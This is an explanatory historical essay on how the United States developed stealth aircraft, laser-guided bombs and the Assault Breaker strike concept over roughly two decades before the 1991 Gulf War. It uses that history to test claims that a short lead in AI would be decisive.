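# The two-decade development of US precision-strike forces before the 1991 Gulf War, and what it implies for claims about an AI lead

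## What was the Second Offset, and why did the United States begin it?

The Second Offset was the American effort in the 1970s and 1980s to make up for the Soviet bloc's larger armies with better conventional technology. Its main products were aircraft that radar could hardly detect, bombs and missiles that steer themselves to a target, airborne radar that tracks vehicles on the ground, and satellite navigation. The United States first used them together in Operation Desert Storm in January and February 1991, the campaign that drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait.

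Many writers cite the US-led victory in the 1991 Gulf War as proof that a technological lead is decisive. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, extended the argument to artificial intelligence, where a lead of one to three years might bring a similar advantage. But the force that won in 1991 had taken about two decades to build, which raises the question of how long a lead in knowledge has to last before it becomes a lead in usable forces.

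### The imbalance in Europe

The effort began with a problem in Germany, where the forces of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance with the communist states of Eastern Europe, outnumbered those of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO). William Perry, who directed Pentagon research from 1977 to 1981, recalled in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Perry on Precision Strike* (1997) that the Pact had about three times as many tanks, artillery pieces and armoured personnel carriers. According to War on the Rocks' *The Cold War Offset Strategy*, Soviet doctrine arranged armoured forces in successive waves, or echelons, so that the second and third could exploit any break the first made. NATO therefore had to worry about troops far behind the front as well as those at it.

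In the 1950s the United States had responded to the same imbalance with nuclear weapons. This first offset was part of the "New Look" policy that President Eisenhower adopted after the Korean War. It used nuclear weapons to make up for the inaccuracy of ordinary bombs. Half of the bombs that the US Eighth Air Force dropped in 1944 fell more than about 3,500 feet from the aiming point, according to *Mitchell Institute 25 Year Desert Storm Anniversary*, a speech published by the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). A nuclear explosion was so large that a miss hardly mattered. The alternative was a weapon that did not miss, which nobody could build in quantity in the 1950s.

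Relying on nuclear weapons worked only while the Soviet Union could not retaliate in kind. Schlesinger (1974), then Secretary of Defense, told Congress in *Strategic Forces* that the United States had a virtual nuclear monopoly before 1960. But the Soviets had been closing the gap for years, and by 1978 they had more warheads, 25,393 to 24,243 (Grant 2016). Once the two sides reached rough parity, NATO's threat to stop tanks with nuclear weapons lost much of its credibility, because carrying it out would start an exchange that would devastate NATO's own members too. West Germany, where many of the warheads would have exploded, had never liked the plan.

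American leaders judged the obvious alternative, matching the Pact tank for tank, neither practical nor politically feasible, according to *Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Lippitz and colleagues, 2003). The Institute for Defense Analyses wrote this history for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's sponsor of high-risk research. Budget figures make that judgement plausible. Annual US defence spending fell by 35% in real terms between 1969 and 1975, according to a Department of Defense paper. The Soviet Union also outspent the United States on investment in forces by about $240 billion in 1980 dollars over the 1970s, according to the same paper's comparison, which used CIA estimates.

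### Two wars as evidence

NATO also counted on superior aircraft to slow a Soviet advance. Soviet-made air defences in Vietnam had already raised doubts about this, and the doubts became acute after Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Their armies advanced under a dense cover of Soviet surface-to-air missiles and anti-aircraft guns. Israel flew American aircraft, so American officers read the results as a preview of war in Germany.

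Israel lost about 100 aircraft in less than three weeks, according to *The Yom Kippur War* (Doyle, 2016), a Royal Air Force officer's thesis that draws on declassified American reports. One of those reports lists 85 losses of the two main strike aircraft, the F-4 Phantom and the A-4 Skyhawk. Missiles, alone or together with guns, brought down about half of the 85. Enemy fighters accounted for only three of the 32 Phantoms lost.

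The opening days were the worst for the Israeli air force. At dawn on 7 October, over the Golan Heights, Syrian missiles shot down all four Skyhawks of one flight and two of the next, and the infantry commander who had called for them stopped asking for air support. Later that day the air force attacked the missile batteries. It destroyed one and lost six Phantoms, and ten more returned heavily damaged. By evening Israel had lost 14 aircraft in 272 strike sorties on that front, or about one for every twenty sorties. At that loss rate, an air force that flew each aircraft once a day and received no replacements would lose about two-fifths of its aircraft in ten days.

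Israeli aircraft losses on the Egyptian front fell sharply after Israeli tanks crossed the Suez Canal on 16 October and overran missile sites. From then until the ceasefire, the air force lost four aircraft in 2,261 strike sorties over the Sinai. Some observers, including the Israeli general and later president Chaim Herzog, still concluded that aircraft would matter less in future battles. Doyle thinks they gave too much weight to the first days of the war. The two loss rates support this view, since aircraft remained effective where the missiles had first been removed. The US Air Force could therefore learn to suppress air defences or find a way to fly past them undetected. The second approach became the stealth programme.

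Both wars also offered evidence about guided weapons. According to the Department of War speaker, American forces used about 10,000 guided munitions in Vietnam in 1972 alone. In 1973 the two sides together lost close to 3,000 tanks. Doyle quotes the historian Martin van Creveld's estimate that this was a third of all the tanks NATO's members could muster. Guided anti-tank missiles caused some of the losses, but so did better tank guns and some poor early Israeli tactics. An outnumbered defender could still take some comfort from the losses, since Soviet tanks would be as exposed as Israeli ones.

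More worryingly, both sides began to run out of ammunition after a week. American analysts studied NATO's plan for a fighting withdrawal with short-range guided missiles and found that units would run out of missiles before they stopped the Soviet armour. NATO therefore also needed a non-nuclear way to strike the waves behind the leading one before they reached the front.

### The planning programme of 1973 to 1975

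A group of officials and outside analysts was already working on that problem. DARPA and the Defense Nuclear Agency, which advised commands on nuclear operations, jointly funded the Long Range Research and Development Planning Program. Steven Lukasik, then DARPA's director, chaired its steering committee. According to records cited by Van Atta and colleagues, the programme's Advanced Technology Panel first met on 31 August 1973 and issued its final report on 30 April 1975. That first meeting was five weeks before the October war, so the war cannot have prompted the programme, though it surely sharpened the discussion.

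The official aim was to give a president more options for responding to limited Soviet aggression. One panel wrote scenarios for possible conflicts in Europe and Asia, using real maps and targets and realistic timings. The Advanced Technology Panel and a Munitions Panel then described the weapons those conflicts would require. Participants considered nuclear and conventional options side by side, and because they worked outside the normal chain of command, they could consider ideas that a military service might have blocked. They converged on conventional weapons with "near zero miss", accurate enough to do jobs that planners had assigned to nuclear warheads.

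The Defense Nuclear Agency then sponsored a follow-on study under the analyst Joseph Braddock, which predicted in detail how the Warsaw Pact would attack. Braddock's group found that a few nuclear weapons per Army division could disrupt the assault, and that sufficiently accurate conventional weapons could do the same. The conventional version needed five things:

- an airborne radar able to detect movement up to 300 kilometres inside enemy territory
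- a ground radar for the close battle, out to 20 kilometres
- a guided missile that could carry a load of smaller munitions to the target area
- munitions that would find and attack vehicles by themselves after release
- a targeting system that combined radar, intelligence reports and messages quickly enough to be useful

In the summer of 1976 the Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's panel of outside scientific advisers, reviewed the available technology and concluded that engineers could combine existing parts into a working system. The board noted that nobody had tried this and recommended a trial, which became the Assault Breaker project. The central idea of the precision-strike force and a list of its components were therefore written down fifteen years before Desert Storm.

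### Brown and Perry's strategy

Jimmy Carter became president in January 1977 and made Harold Brown, a physicist who had once held the Pentagon's top research post, Secretary of Defense. Brown gave that post to Perry, whose background was in defence electronics, and told him to help him "deal with the Soviets". Malcolm Currie, the previous research chief, and George Heilmeier, whom Currie had put in charge of DARPA, had already begun the main technical projects by 1975, and Heilmeier stayed on to brief Perry. Perry turned this promising research into a defence strategy backed by the Secretary's authority.

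Perry called the intended result a "reconnaissance strike force". It combined precision weapons, stealth aircraft to deliver them, and an intelligence and reconnaissance system to find the targets. Each depended on the others, since an accurate bomb is of little use to a crew that cannot find the target or survive the flight to it. In 1978 Perry told Congress the goal was to see every high-value target on the battlefield at any time, hit any target seen and destroy any target hit. Part of the argument for this force was that a race in tank production suited the Soviet economy, whereas sensors, computers and precision guidance drew on industries in which Perry expected the American lead to last.

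Critics argued that the confusion of combat would defeat such delicate technology, and that ordinary soldiers and airmen could not operate or maintain it. Perry recalled these objections in 1997, after the technology had worked in the Gulf War, and may not have put them at their strongest. They were reasonable at the time. Laser-guided bombs had worked in Vietnam, but nobody used the whole combination against an enemy until 1991.

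"Second Offset" is largely a label applied in hindsight. Van Atta and colleagues write that Brown and Perry themselves used the name "Offset Strategy", though the source cited for this is a 1994 magazine article. The word "Second" was certainly added later. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported an August 2014 speech in which Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, presented the nuclear build-up of the 1950s and the conventional build-up of the 1970s as precedents for a third offset. Public debate in the 1970s was mostly about nuclear arms, and Grant notes that the conventional programme was seldom discussed outside congressional hearings.

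The label also makes the effort look more like a single plan than it was. *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (Westwick, 2021) attributes the first push for stealth to technical managers in the middle ranks of the Pentagon and the Air Force. The Army's new tanks and helicopters, the all-volunteer force and more realistic training were part of a wider rebuilding after Vietnam. Brown traced the pursuit of accuracy to an Air Force study of 1963. The starting date is therefore partly a matter of choice. The effort began about eighteen years before Desert Storm if counted from the planning programme of 1973, 28 years before if counted from the 1963 study, and only fourteen years before if counted from Perry's appointment.

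### From concept to fielded force

Four groups had to agree before a weapon reached the troops. DARPA could fund research and a trial but could not buy weapons for the forces. The Office of the Secretary of Defense, the civilian leadership that included Brown and Perry, set priorities and could push a reluctant service to accept a project. The Army, Navy and Air Force managed the purchase, trained the crews and wrote the tactics, and a new weapon competed for money with those they already wanted. Congress approved the funding and could cut or protect a programme each year.

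DARPA's budget almost doubled between 1977 and 1981, but the largest spending came later, when factories began delivering equipment. Brown, whom Grant quotes, said that the Carter administration initiated and developed the programmes, the Reagan administration paid for much of the equipment, and the Bush administration used it. Support for a weapon therefore had to last through changes of president and party.

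The work itself passes through several stages, which can overlap:

- **Concept.** Somebody describes a military problem and a system that might solve it.
- **Demonstration.** Engineers show that the technology works, often with a test article that no unit could take to war.
- **Development.** They turn the demonstrated idea into a weapon that is reliable, that ordinary crews can maintain and that fits the aircraft or launchers in service.
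- **Production.** Factories make the weapon in quantity, at a cost the service can bear.
- **Fielding.** The service puts it into trained units in useful numbers, with spare parts and tactics for its use.

A service declares initial operational capability early in fielding, when its first unit can use the new system. Historians often treat that date as the weapon's arrival, although one squadron is only a small part of a fleet.

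Success at one stage of development does not guarantee success at the next. Van Atta and colleagues found that a convincing demonstration was seldom enough to make a service buy a system. The services were understandably reluctant, because a newly demonstrated system is immature, making it dependable costs money, and it may threaten programmes on which careers and plans already depend. Production can also be a barrier. Kelly Johnson, who founded Lockheed's Skunk Works design shop, maintained that the Soviets could not have copied the SR-71 spy plane even with the blueprints, because they could not cut, shape and weld titanium as Lockheed's workers did. Westwick makes the same point about stealth aircraft, whose coatings and surfaces required as much invention in manufacturing as in design.

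### Research lead, build-up time and fielded gap

Arguments based on the Gulf War often fail to distinguish between a research lead, build-up time and the fielded gap. A research lead is how much earlier one side reaches a given level of knowledge than its rival. Build-up time is the number of years from the first serious proposal of a system to its fielding. The fielded gap is the difference in technology between the forces that two sides can use at a given date, and it is the only one of the three that matters on the day of a battle.

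Suppose one side gains the necessary knowledge *L* years before its rival and then takes *B*₁ years to build a force, while the rival takes *B*₂ years to build one after gaining the same knowledge. The leader is then the only side with the new force for *L* + *B*₂ − *B*₁ years. With a lead of two years and build-ups of fifteen years on both sides, the advantage lasts two years and begins only in year fifteen. If the rival takes twenty years to build, the advantage lasts seven. If the leader takes eighteen years and the rival fifteen, the rival fields its force a year before the leader.

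In the Cold War, how quickly each side could build a precision-strike force seems to have mattered more than how well it understood the technology. Soviet theorists grasped early what stealth and guided weapons would mean together, and by Westwick's account they saw some of the implications before the Americans did. But Leese (2023) quotes a Soviet admission that the country could not equal the quality of American arms "for a generation or two", because modern military power rested on computers, which American children played with before they started school but not every Soviet office had.

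Iraq had bought nearly all its major weapons from the Soviet Union and was not part of the US-Soviet research race. In 1991 it faced an American force that had taken about eighteen years to develop. The gap between their fielded forces was wide, but it does not directly measure how many years American laboratories were ahead of Soviet ones, because it compares the United States with a Soviet customer.

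## How did stealth aircraft and laser-guided bombs reach the force?

The F-117 stealth fighter and the laser-guided bombs it dropped on Iraq in 1991 reached the Air Force by very different routes. The Air Force first used the bombs in combat in 1968, about three years after it began work on them, but for the next two decades only a few units specialized in them. The aircraft took nine years to go from a conversation in the Pentagon to a first operational unit, even though its backers protected its budget and hurried it past most of the usual obstacles.

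### The Harvey idea

In 1974 Chuck Myers, who ran air warfare programmes in the Pentagon's research office, told Robert Moore of DARPA about an aircraft he called Harvey, after the invisible rabbit in a play and film. Van Atta and colleagues begin their history of stealth with this conversation. Myers wanted a combat aircraft that was hard to detect by radar, heat, sound or sight. He wanted its shape and coatings alone to hide it, so that it would not need other aircraft to jam enemy radars.

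Protecting strike aircraft had come to require many other aircraft. When American aircraft attacked the Paul Doumer Bridge in Hanoi in May 1972, 27 aircraft protected the 16 F-4 Phantoms that carried the bombs. Eight other Phantoms dropped chaff, strips of metal foil that clutter a radar screen, four aircraft jammed radars, and 15 targeted the radars that guided missiles.

Shortly after the conversation, Malcolm Currie, then the Pentagon's research chief, sent a memo complaining of a lack of innovation and inviting radical proposals. Moore submitted Myers's idea under the name "High Stealth Aircraft", borrowing the word "stealth" from anti-submarine warfare.

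The science behind stealth was already about twenty years old. According to Westwick, the Air Force had paid for research on how objects scatter radar waves since the 1950s, much of it at universities in Michigan and Ohio. Engineers first applied the results in the 1960s to the re-entry vehicles that carry missile warheads. Lockheed also used radar-absorbing materials on the SR-71 spy plane. But aircraft designers had accepted such features only where they did little harm to flying performance, and Myers proposed to give them priority over performance.

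### Why the radar echo had to shrink ten-thousandfold

DARPA and the Air Force wanted to cut the distance at which Soviet radars could detect an aircraft by a factor of ten. This required cutting the aircraft's radar cross-section by a factor of 10,000, because detection range varies with the fourth root of the cross-section.

A radar transmits a pulse and picks up the echo. The pulse spreads out as it travels, so its strength at the aircraft falls with the square of the distance *R*. The echo spreads out too, and weakens by the same factor on the way back. The power that reaches the radar is therefore proportional to σ/*R*⁴, where σ is the aircraft's radar cross section. The cross section measures how strongly an object reflects radar, expressed as the frontal area of a large metal sphere that would return the same echo. Since a radar needs some minimum echo to detect anything, its maximum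 range varies with the fourth root of σ.

Suppose a radar can detect an ordinary fighter at 200 kilometres. Halving the fighter's cross section reduces that range only to about 168 kilometres, and cutting it tenfold reduces the range to 112. To bring the range down to 20 kilometres, designers must divide the cross section by 10,000. An aircraft flying at 900 kilometres an hour takes more than 13 minutes to cover 200 kilometres but only 80 seconds to cover 20, which leaves a missile crew little time to react. The area that each radar covers also shrinks a hundredfold, so gaps open between stations whose coverage used to overlap. Real cross sections vary with the viewing angle and the radar's wavelength, so an aircraft may be much easier to detect from some directions than from others.

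An aircraft's shape affects its radar cross section far more than its size does. Shrinking the aircraft was impractical, since one a ten-thousandth of the size would be a gnat, as Westwick puts it. A flat metal plate of one square metre, squarely facing a radar with a wavelength of three centimetres, has a cross section of about 14,000 square metres because it reflects the energy straight back. Tilting the plate sends nearly all of that energy in another direction.

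### Ufimtsev's theory and Lockheed's program

A tilted plate still returns a faint radar echo, much of it from its edges, and the standard theory was poor at calculating edge echoes. Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at a Moscow radio-engineering institute, developed a better method. He published it openly in the 1960s as *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*, and an Air Force office that handled Soviet technical literature translated it into English.

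In 1975 Denys Overholser, an engineer at Lockheed, read the translation and saw that a computer could use the formulas to predict the radar cross section of a whole aircraft. The formulas covered only certain simple shapes, so the aircraft had to be made up of those shapes, in practice flat panels. The program could then calculate the echo from each panel and edge and combine them to give the aircraft's echo in any direction. Designers could change an angle, run the calculation again and compare the results, so they could use the program to design an aircraft as well as to assess one. According to Van Atta and colleagues, Lockheed finished the first version, ECHO I, in less than six weeks. Tests on models confirmed its predictions. Lockheed's rival Northrop had until then been better at predicting cross sections, but both firms had relied on rules of thumb and measurement.

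The faceted shape that came out of this process tends to make an aircraft unstable, and keeping it in the air takes faster corrections than a pilot can make. Lockheed could solve the problem with computerised flight controls, which NASA and the Air Force had been developing for over a decade. Many of the firm's engineers, including Kelly Johnson, still objected to the shape, and Westwick reports that managers overcame their resistance only by putting radar specialists in charge. Northrop gave its aerodynamics experts more influence and lost the first contest with a compromise design.

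Historians disagree about who deserves credit for spotting Ufimtsev's work. Westwick thinks Northrop's engineers in particular recognised its importance. Collier (2026) writes in *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth* that Northrop drew on Soviet papers in research that began in the late 1960s. The Air Force then made Northrop's unclassified results available to Lockheed, probably through a library for bidders. The accounts are compatible if Northrop understood the theory first and Overholser turned it into a practical design program. In either case, the Soviet Union had the theory before the United States did. Ufimtsev's institute tried applying it to aircraft, but the Soviet military showed no interest.

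### The Have Blue demonstrator

Lockheed nearly missed DARPA's competition. DARPA had first paid McDonnell Douglas, Northrop and the radar maker Hughes to study how small an aircraft's radar cross section had to be to escape detection. It had not approached Lockheed, which no longer seemed active in fighters and whose radar work on the SR-71 was a CIA secret. Lockheed got the CIA's permission to share its results and joined without payment, which let it keep the rights to its technology.

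By the summer of 1975 only Lockheed and Northrop had convincing designs. Moore, his colleague Ken Perko and DARPA director George Heilmeier decided the claimed improvement was so large that nobody would believe it until a full-scale aircraft had flown. Heilmeier also refused to go ahead without the Air Force.

The Air Force saw little use for the aircraft. Keeping its radar cross section small would make it slow and clumsy, unable to fight other aircraft and limited to flying at night. The Air Force also badly wanted the fighter that became the F-16, and feared losing the funding for it. Currie settled the matter with General David Jones, the Air Force chief of staff, who agreed to support the demonstration as long as the money did not come from existing programmes, especially the F-16, according to Van Atta and colleagues. Moore later said DARPA should have been ready to proceed alone, because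 the Air Force would have had to support it once an aircraft had flown past a radar undetected. He may be right about the demonstration, but fielding the aircraft would still have depended on the Air Force.

After four months of design work and model tests, Lockheed won a contract in 1976 for two aircraft, code-named Have Blue. Each weighed 12,500 pounds fully loaded, about a quarter of the weight of the later F-117. Neither had weapons, targeting equipment, a pressurised cockpit or the means to refuel in the air, and only the second had radar-absorbing coatings. Pentagon officials limited the project to finding out whether an aircraft with such a small radar cross section could fly.

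The first Have Blue aircraft flew in 1977, 20 months after the contract, and tests confirmed its very low radar cross section. Both aircraft crashed, the second with only two or three flights left in the programme. Meanwhile, the Air Force had begun work on the systems Have Blue lacked. The most important was an infrared system for finding and aiming at targets, which the Air Force demonstrated between 1977 and 1979. The system detected heat and transmitted nothing, so unlike a radar it would not reveal the aircraft's position.

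### An operational aircraft in four years

Perry, who succeeded Currie in 1977, wanted a usable weapon as soon as possible. His office looked at fighter, bomber and reconnaissance versions and chose a small attack aircraft. Secretary of Defense Brown agreed that only technical difficulty, not lack of money, should delay the aircraft. The Pentagon gave Lockheed the go-ahead in late 1978 and asked for an initial operational capability in four years. To save time, Lockheed skipped the usual prototype stage and started production while it was still developing the aircraft.

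The F-117 first flew on 18 June 1981, 31 months after the decision, according to Air Combat Command's *F-117A Nighthawk (Retired)*. Van Atta and colleagues date the first delivery to 1981, but Air Combat Command, the Air Force organisation that operated the aircraft, dates it to 1982, and the Federation of American Scientists to August 1982. The first unit became operational in October 1983, about a year later than Perry had asked for.

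Perry had aimed for a wing of 75 aircraft, but Lockheed delivered 59 over eight years, about seven a year. The last arrived in July 1990, a few weeks before Iraq invaded Kuwait. If the war had come in 1984, the Air Force would have had the technology but only a handful of aircraft.

Perry did much to keep the programme moving. He chaired a review every two months, heard the panel's views and made the decisions himself. He told the Air Force's programme manager to report any bureaucratic delay, and after he intervened a few times, delays became much rarer. He put all stealth projects, including those for ships and cruise missiles, under one office. The office also paid for work on defeating stealth, which gave the secret programme a source of independent criticism.

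Secrecy also protected the programme, because most members of Congress could not question a budget they did not know about. According to Collier, eight members knew of the stealth programmes. Fewer auditors and procurement officers could monitor Lockheed's work. The Air Force did not acknowledge the aircraft until November 1988, five years after it had entered service.

But secrecy cannot have been the main reason for the speed. The B-2 bomber was even more secret, yet Northrop won the contract in 1981 and the aircraft did not enter combat until 1999. An exercise against simulated Soviet defences forced Northrop to redesign it to fly low as well as high, and the programme ultimately cost $44.7 billion for about 20 aircraft. Westwick estimates that security added perhaps 15 percent to the B-2's cost, partly because new employees were paid for weeks or months while they waited for clearance.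 The F-117 was a smaller aircraft with a narrower job, and engineers had already settled its hardest question with a demonstrator.

Smith, Shulman and Leonard studied the F-117 programme for RAND, a research organisation that often works for the Air Force. Their report, *Application of F-117 Acquisition Strategy to Other Programs* (1996), identified two features worth copying, the programme office's unusual authority and a contract with very few performance requirements. Both depend on trust between the government and the contractor, and the researchers thought the full set of circumstances was unlikely to recur.

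The programme also ran less smoothly than officials first claimed. *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the Air Force later admitted to a Senate subcommittee that it had faced "several fiscal, performance, and schedule challenges", including high inflation and a shortage of aerospace workers. The article puts the price of each aircraft at $42.6 million, not counting research and support. At that price, the 59 aircraft cost about $2.5 billion to build.

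The F-117 kept its advantage well beyond 1991. Air defences first shot one down on 27 March 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. Van Atta and colleagues give the year as 2001, but the campaign began on 24 March 1999 and lasted 78 days. After the loss, Navy jamming aircraft accompanied the stealth aircraft, support Myers had hoped to do without. No rival had a comparable aircraft in service at that time. China's first entered service in 2018, according to DARPA.

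### How a bomb follows reflected light

A laser-guided bomb is an ordinary bomb fitted with a guidance kit, which has a light sensor in the nose and small steering fins. Someone, usually in an aircraft, points a laser at the target, which scatters some of the light back into the sky. A filter in front of the sensor blocks nearly everything except the laser's wavelength, which lies just beyond visible red. The sensor has four quadrants. If more light falls on one quadrant than on the others, the bomb is pointing away from the laser spot, and the fins turn it back. The fins on early kits always moved to full deflection, so they could not make fine adjustments, but frequent corrections kept the bomb close to its course.

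The laser-guided bomb had no engine, so its fins could correct only a limited error. The crew had to drop it into a cone rising from the target, within which its sensor could detect the reflected laser light. The cone was about 6,000 feet across at 12,000 feet above the target and narrowed toward the target. Someone then had to keep the laser on the target for the roughly 30 seconds the bomb took to fall.

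According to Watts's *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (2007), an Air Force study group suggested laser guidance in 1958, two years before anyone had built a laser. Between 1962 and 1965, Army engineers in Huntsville, Alabama, developed a pulsed laser and a detector that could pick out its spot from a distance. They showed their results to Colonel Joe Davis at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, one of the few people there who believed the method would work. The Air Force started a programme to test it on bombs in the spring of 1965.

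The first test of a laser-guided bomb probably came later than April 1965, the date Van Atta and colleagues give. According to Watts's more detailed chronology, the Air Force awarded the contracts for prototypes only late that year, and the makers demonstrated them between mid-1966 and early 1967. April 1965 is more plausibly when the programme began.

Two firms competed to make the laser guidance kit for bombs, and the cheaper design won. North American Autonetics' prototype did better at first, but the firm made only four drops. The best two landed 24 and 52 feet from the target. Texas Instruments had a simpler and cheaper kit, so it could afford eight drops and improve the kit between them. Four of the eight landed 10 to 27 feet from the target. In May 1967 the company won a $1.35 million contract for 50 kits.

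### The bridges of North Vietnam

The Air Force tried laser-guided bombs in combat between May and August 1968, over the southernmost part of North Vietnam. Crews dropped 76, and more than half hit their targets directly. Half of the unguided bombs that F-105 pilots had dropped on heavily defended targets farther north missed by more than 500 feet. In 1969 crews released 1,601 of the 2,000-pound laser-guided version. About 85 percent guided properly, and these missed by an average of 9.6 feet, close enough to destroy most targets. The comparison somewhat overstates the new bomb's advantage because its crews faced weaker defences, but that alone can hardly explain a fiftyfold difference.

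The main weakness was how crews aimed the laser. One Phantom dropped the bomb while a second flew a steady turn around the target, its back-seat crewman pointing the laser out through the side of the canopy. Near Hanoi, an aircraft on such a predictable path would probably have been shot down. The remedy was Pave Knife, a pod under the aircraft that could swivel to keep the laser on the target while the pilot dived, turned and pulled away. The Air Force had only six pods in April 1972 and lost two in July. General John Vogt, who commanded the air campaign, planned his raids around the few he had and surrounded the aircraft carrying them with escorts.

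The Paul Doumer Bridge, which crosses the Red River in Hanoi, carried all the rail traffic from China into the city. Van Atta and colleagues mistakenly place it in South Vietnam in one chapter. They also write that two pilots destroyed it on 10 May 1972, after some 200 sorties with unguided bombs had failed. That account understates the raid's size by leaving out the other attackers and the 27 supporting aircraft that the same study counts elsewhere. Watts points out that the first four attackers carried television-guided Walleye bombs, not laser-guided ones. Walleyes homed on visual contrast and tended to drift when shadows interfered.

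Three days later Phantoms attacked the Thanh Hoa Bridge, about 70 miles south of Hanoi. Between 1965 and 1968 American forces had flown some 870 sorties against it and lost 11 aircraft without bringing down a span. This time 14 Phantoms dropped 24 laser-guided and 48 unguided bombs and knocked one end of the bridge off its support. Trains could not cross for the rest of the year, but the North Vietnamese soon had trucks moving over it again, and American aircraft had to return several times. Cloud had also kept aircraft from using laser-guided bombs on an earlier attempt, on 27 April.

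Laser-guided bombs let commanders attack targets they had previously avoided. On 10 June crews destroyed the generators of a hydroelectric plant northwest of Hanoi without breaching the dam beneath them. By October the Air Force had destroyed more than a hundred bridges. But Watts estimates that laser-guided bombs made up at most a third of one percent of the eight million tons of munitions that American aircraft dropped in the whole war.

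### Why the bomb remained a speciality until 1991

When the Air Force went to war with Iraq in 1991, many of its leaders still expected unguided bombs to do most of the damage, although a planner who saw these results in 1973 might have predicted that it would convert most of its bombing to laser guidance within a few years.

They had some good reasons. A laser needs clear air, and the Air Force was preparing for a war in Germany. Vogt, who took command of the American air forces in Europe after Vietnam, told an interviewer in 1975 that lasers "simply aren't the answer in that kind of environment". He recalled that the weather had allowed their use for only one eight-hour period during the eleven-day bombing campaign of December 1972. In Europe, he said, darkness or very bad weather prevailed for nine months of the year.

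Engineers could help crews aim laser-guided bombs in the dark, but they could do very little about cloud. Pave Tack, a pod that combined a laser with an infrared camera, reached the F-4 and the F-111F, a long-range strike aircraft, in the early 1980s. It let crews find a target at night and hold the laser on it automatically. A later system, LANTIRN, was meant to let the much more numerous F-16 fly low and aim at night, but the Air Force had only a handful of its targeting sets in the Gulf in 1991. LANTIRN was also expensive. In 1999 the Air Force listed a set at about $4.6 million, including $3.2 million for the targeting pod.

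By contrast, the basic kit for turning an ordinary bomb into a guided one cost only a few thousand dollars in the Vietnam years, according to Van Atta and colleagues. Cost is therefore a better explanation for the shortage of aircraft that could aim the bombs than for any shortage of the simpler bombs.

Plans for fighting the Warsaw Pact created another difficulty, because NATO air forces expected to fly at 500 feet or lower to escape radar-guided missiles, and a bomb released that low could not detect a distant laser spot. According to Watts, the Air Force developed a third generation of kits, Paveway III, with an autopilot that flew the bomb to a point where its sensor could detect the light. This made the kits costly and troublesome. In early 1985 Verne Orr, the Secretary of the Air Force, ended the programme after the service had received fewer than a tenth of the kits it had planned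 to buy.

The F-16 meanwhile seemed to offer a cheaper alternative to guided bombs. Its computer continuously showed the pilot where an unguided bomb would land, and the results on practice ranges were so good that many officers saw little need for guided ones. But the bombing error was an angle, so the miss distance grew with the height of release. In a 45-degree dive, an error of five thousandths of a radian causes a miss of about 25 feet from a height of 3,500 feet, and about 127 feet from 18,000 feet, a common release height over Iraq. Pilots could match the practice results only by flying low enough for guns and small missiles to reach them.

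Watts also blames the culture of fighter squadrons. A pilot's standing depended largely on skill at dive-bombing, which guidance made less important, and commanders preferred buying aircraft to buying munitions. Watts only suspects that status played a part and does not try to prove it. His view that the bombs were a low priority has some support, because the Air Force did not realise until the late 1980s that Europe's humid air weakened laser light more than the air over Vietnam had. The Air Force would presumably have checked this much earlier if it had intended to rely on laser-guided bombs in Germany.

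Aircraft carriers also had little room to store guided bombs, which limited the Navy. The Navy had used Walleye in Vietnam a year before the Air Force tried laser guidance, but Walleye was less accurate than laser-guided bombs and never became as important.

By January 1991 the commander of the air campaign had more than a hundred aircraft that could find a target and guide a bomb to it with a laser, compared with Vogt's six pods in 1972. Most were F-111Fs and F-117s. The F-117, the stealth aircraft, had an infrared and laser system similar to Pave Tack. It had to carry its bombs internally, because a bomb under the wing would have reflected radar. The Air Force adapted Paveway III to fit and combined it with a new warhead for hardened targets. Orr had stopped production of the kit, but demand for these versions eventually led to its resumption.

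## What became of Assault Breaker and its airborne radar?

The F-117 and the laser-guided bomb worked best against fixed targets, such as bridges and bunkers. Assault Breaker, the trial the Defense Science Board recommended in 1976, was DARPA's attempt to use missiles to destroy the later waves of Soviet armour while they were moving. In a test in late 1982, five of its small guided munitions hit five tanks. The radar and the missile that grew out of the project were both used in the 1991 war, but they did not work together as DARPA had planned, and the tank-seeking munition was not ready.

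### Treating tanks like aircraft

A NATO battalion at the front might have faced as many as 120 Soviet tanks within half an hour, according to War on the Rocks. Besides the later waves, Soviet planners intended to send independent armoured formations, called Operational Manoeuvre Groups, quickly through any gap. But NATO planners later estimated that Soviet units 150 kilometres behind the lines were about 72 hours from the fighting, which gave the defenders time to attack them on the way.

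The only non-nuclear way to do so was to send crewed aircraft through the Soviet air defences. In 1975 Leland Strom, a radar expert at DARPA, suggested another. Air-defence crews use radar to track both an approaching aircraft and their own missile, and steer the missile into the aircraft. Strom proposed guiding a missile to a group of tanks in the same way, with small homing munitions to finish the attack.

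Robert Moore, who had taken up the stealth idea at DARPA the year before, asked MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, to turn this into a design. DARPA did not fund the project at first. According to Van Atta and colleagues, some officials objected that it mostly combined existing technology, which was not DARPA's usual business, and that it would take a large share of the agency's money. Robert Fossum, who succeeded Heilmeier as director, approved the project in May 1978. He thought the system "fragile", because it linked several parts that nobody had proved in combat, but considered the possible gain worth the risk. Congress doubted the management arrangements and withheld the first year's funds, so DARPA began with money it already had.

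### From radar echo to tank

The system began with a radar on an aircraft flying behind NATO's own lines. To detect a distant vehicle, the radar had to separate its echo from the much stronger echoes of the ground around it. The Doppler effect makes this possible when the vehicle is moving. Motion toward the radar slightly raises the frequency of the echo, and motion away lowers it. The shift is 2*v*/λ, where *v* is the speed of approach and λ is the radar's wavelength. A tank approaching at 36 kilometres an hour, or ten metres a second, shifts a three-centimetre signal by about 670 cycles per second. The signal's frequency is ten billion cycles per second, but electronics can measure the difference and filter out the stationary ground.

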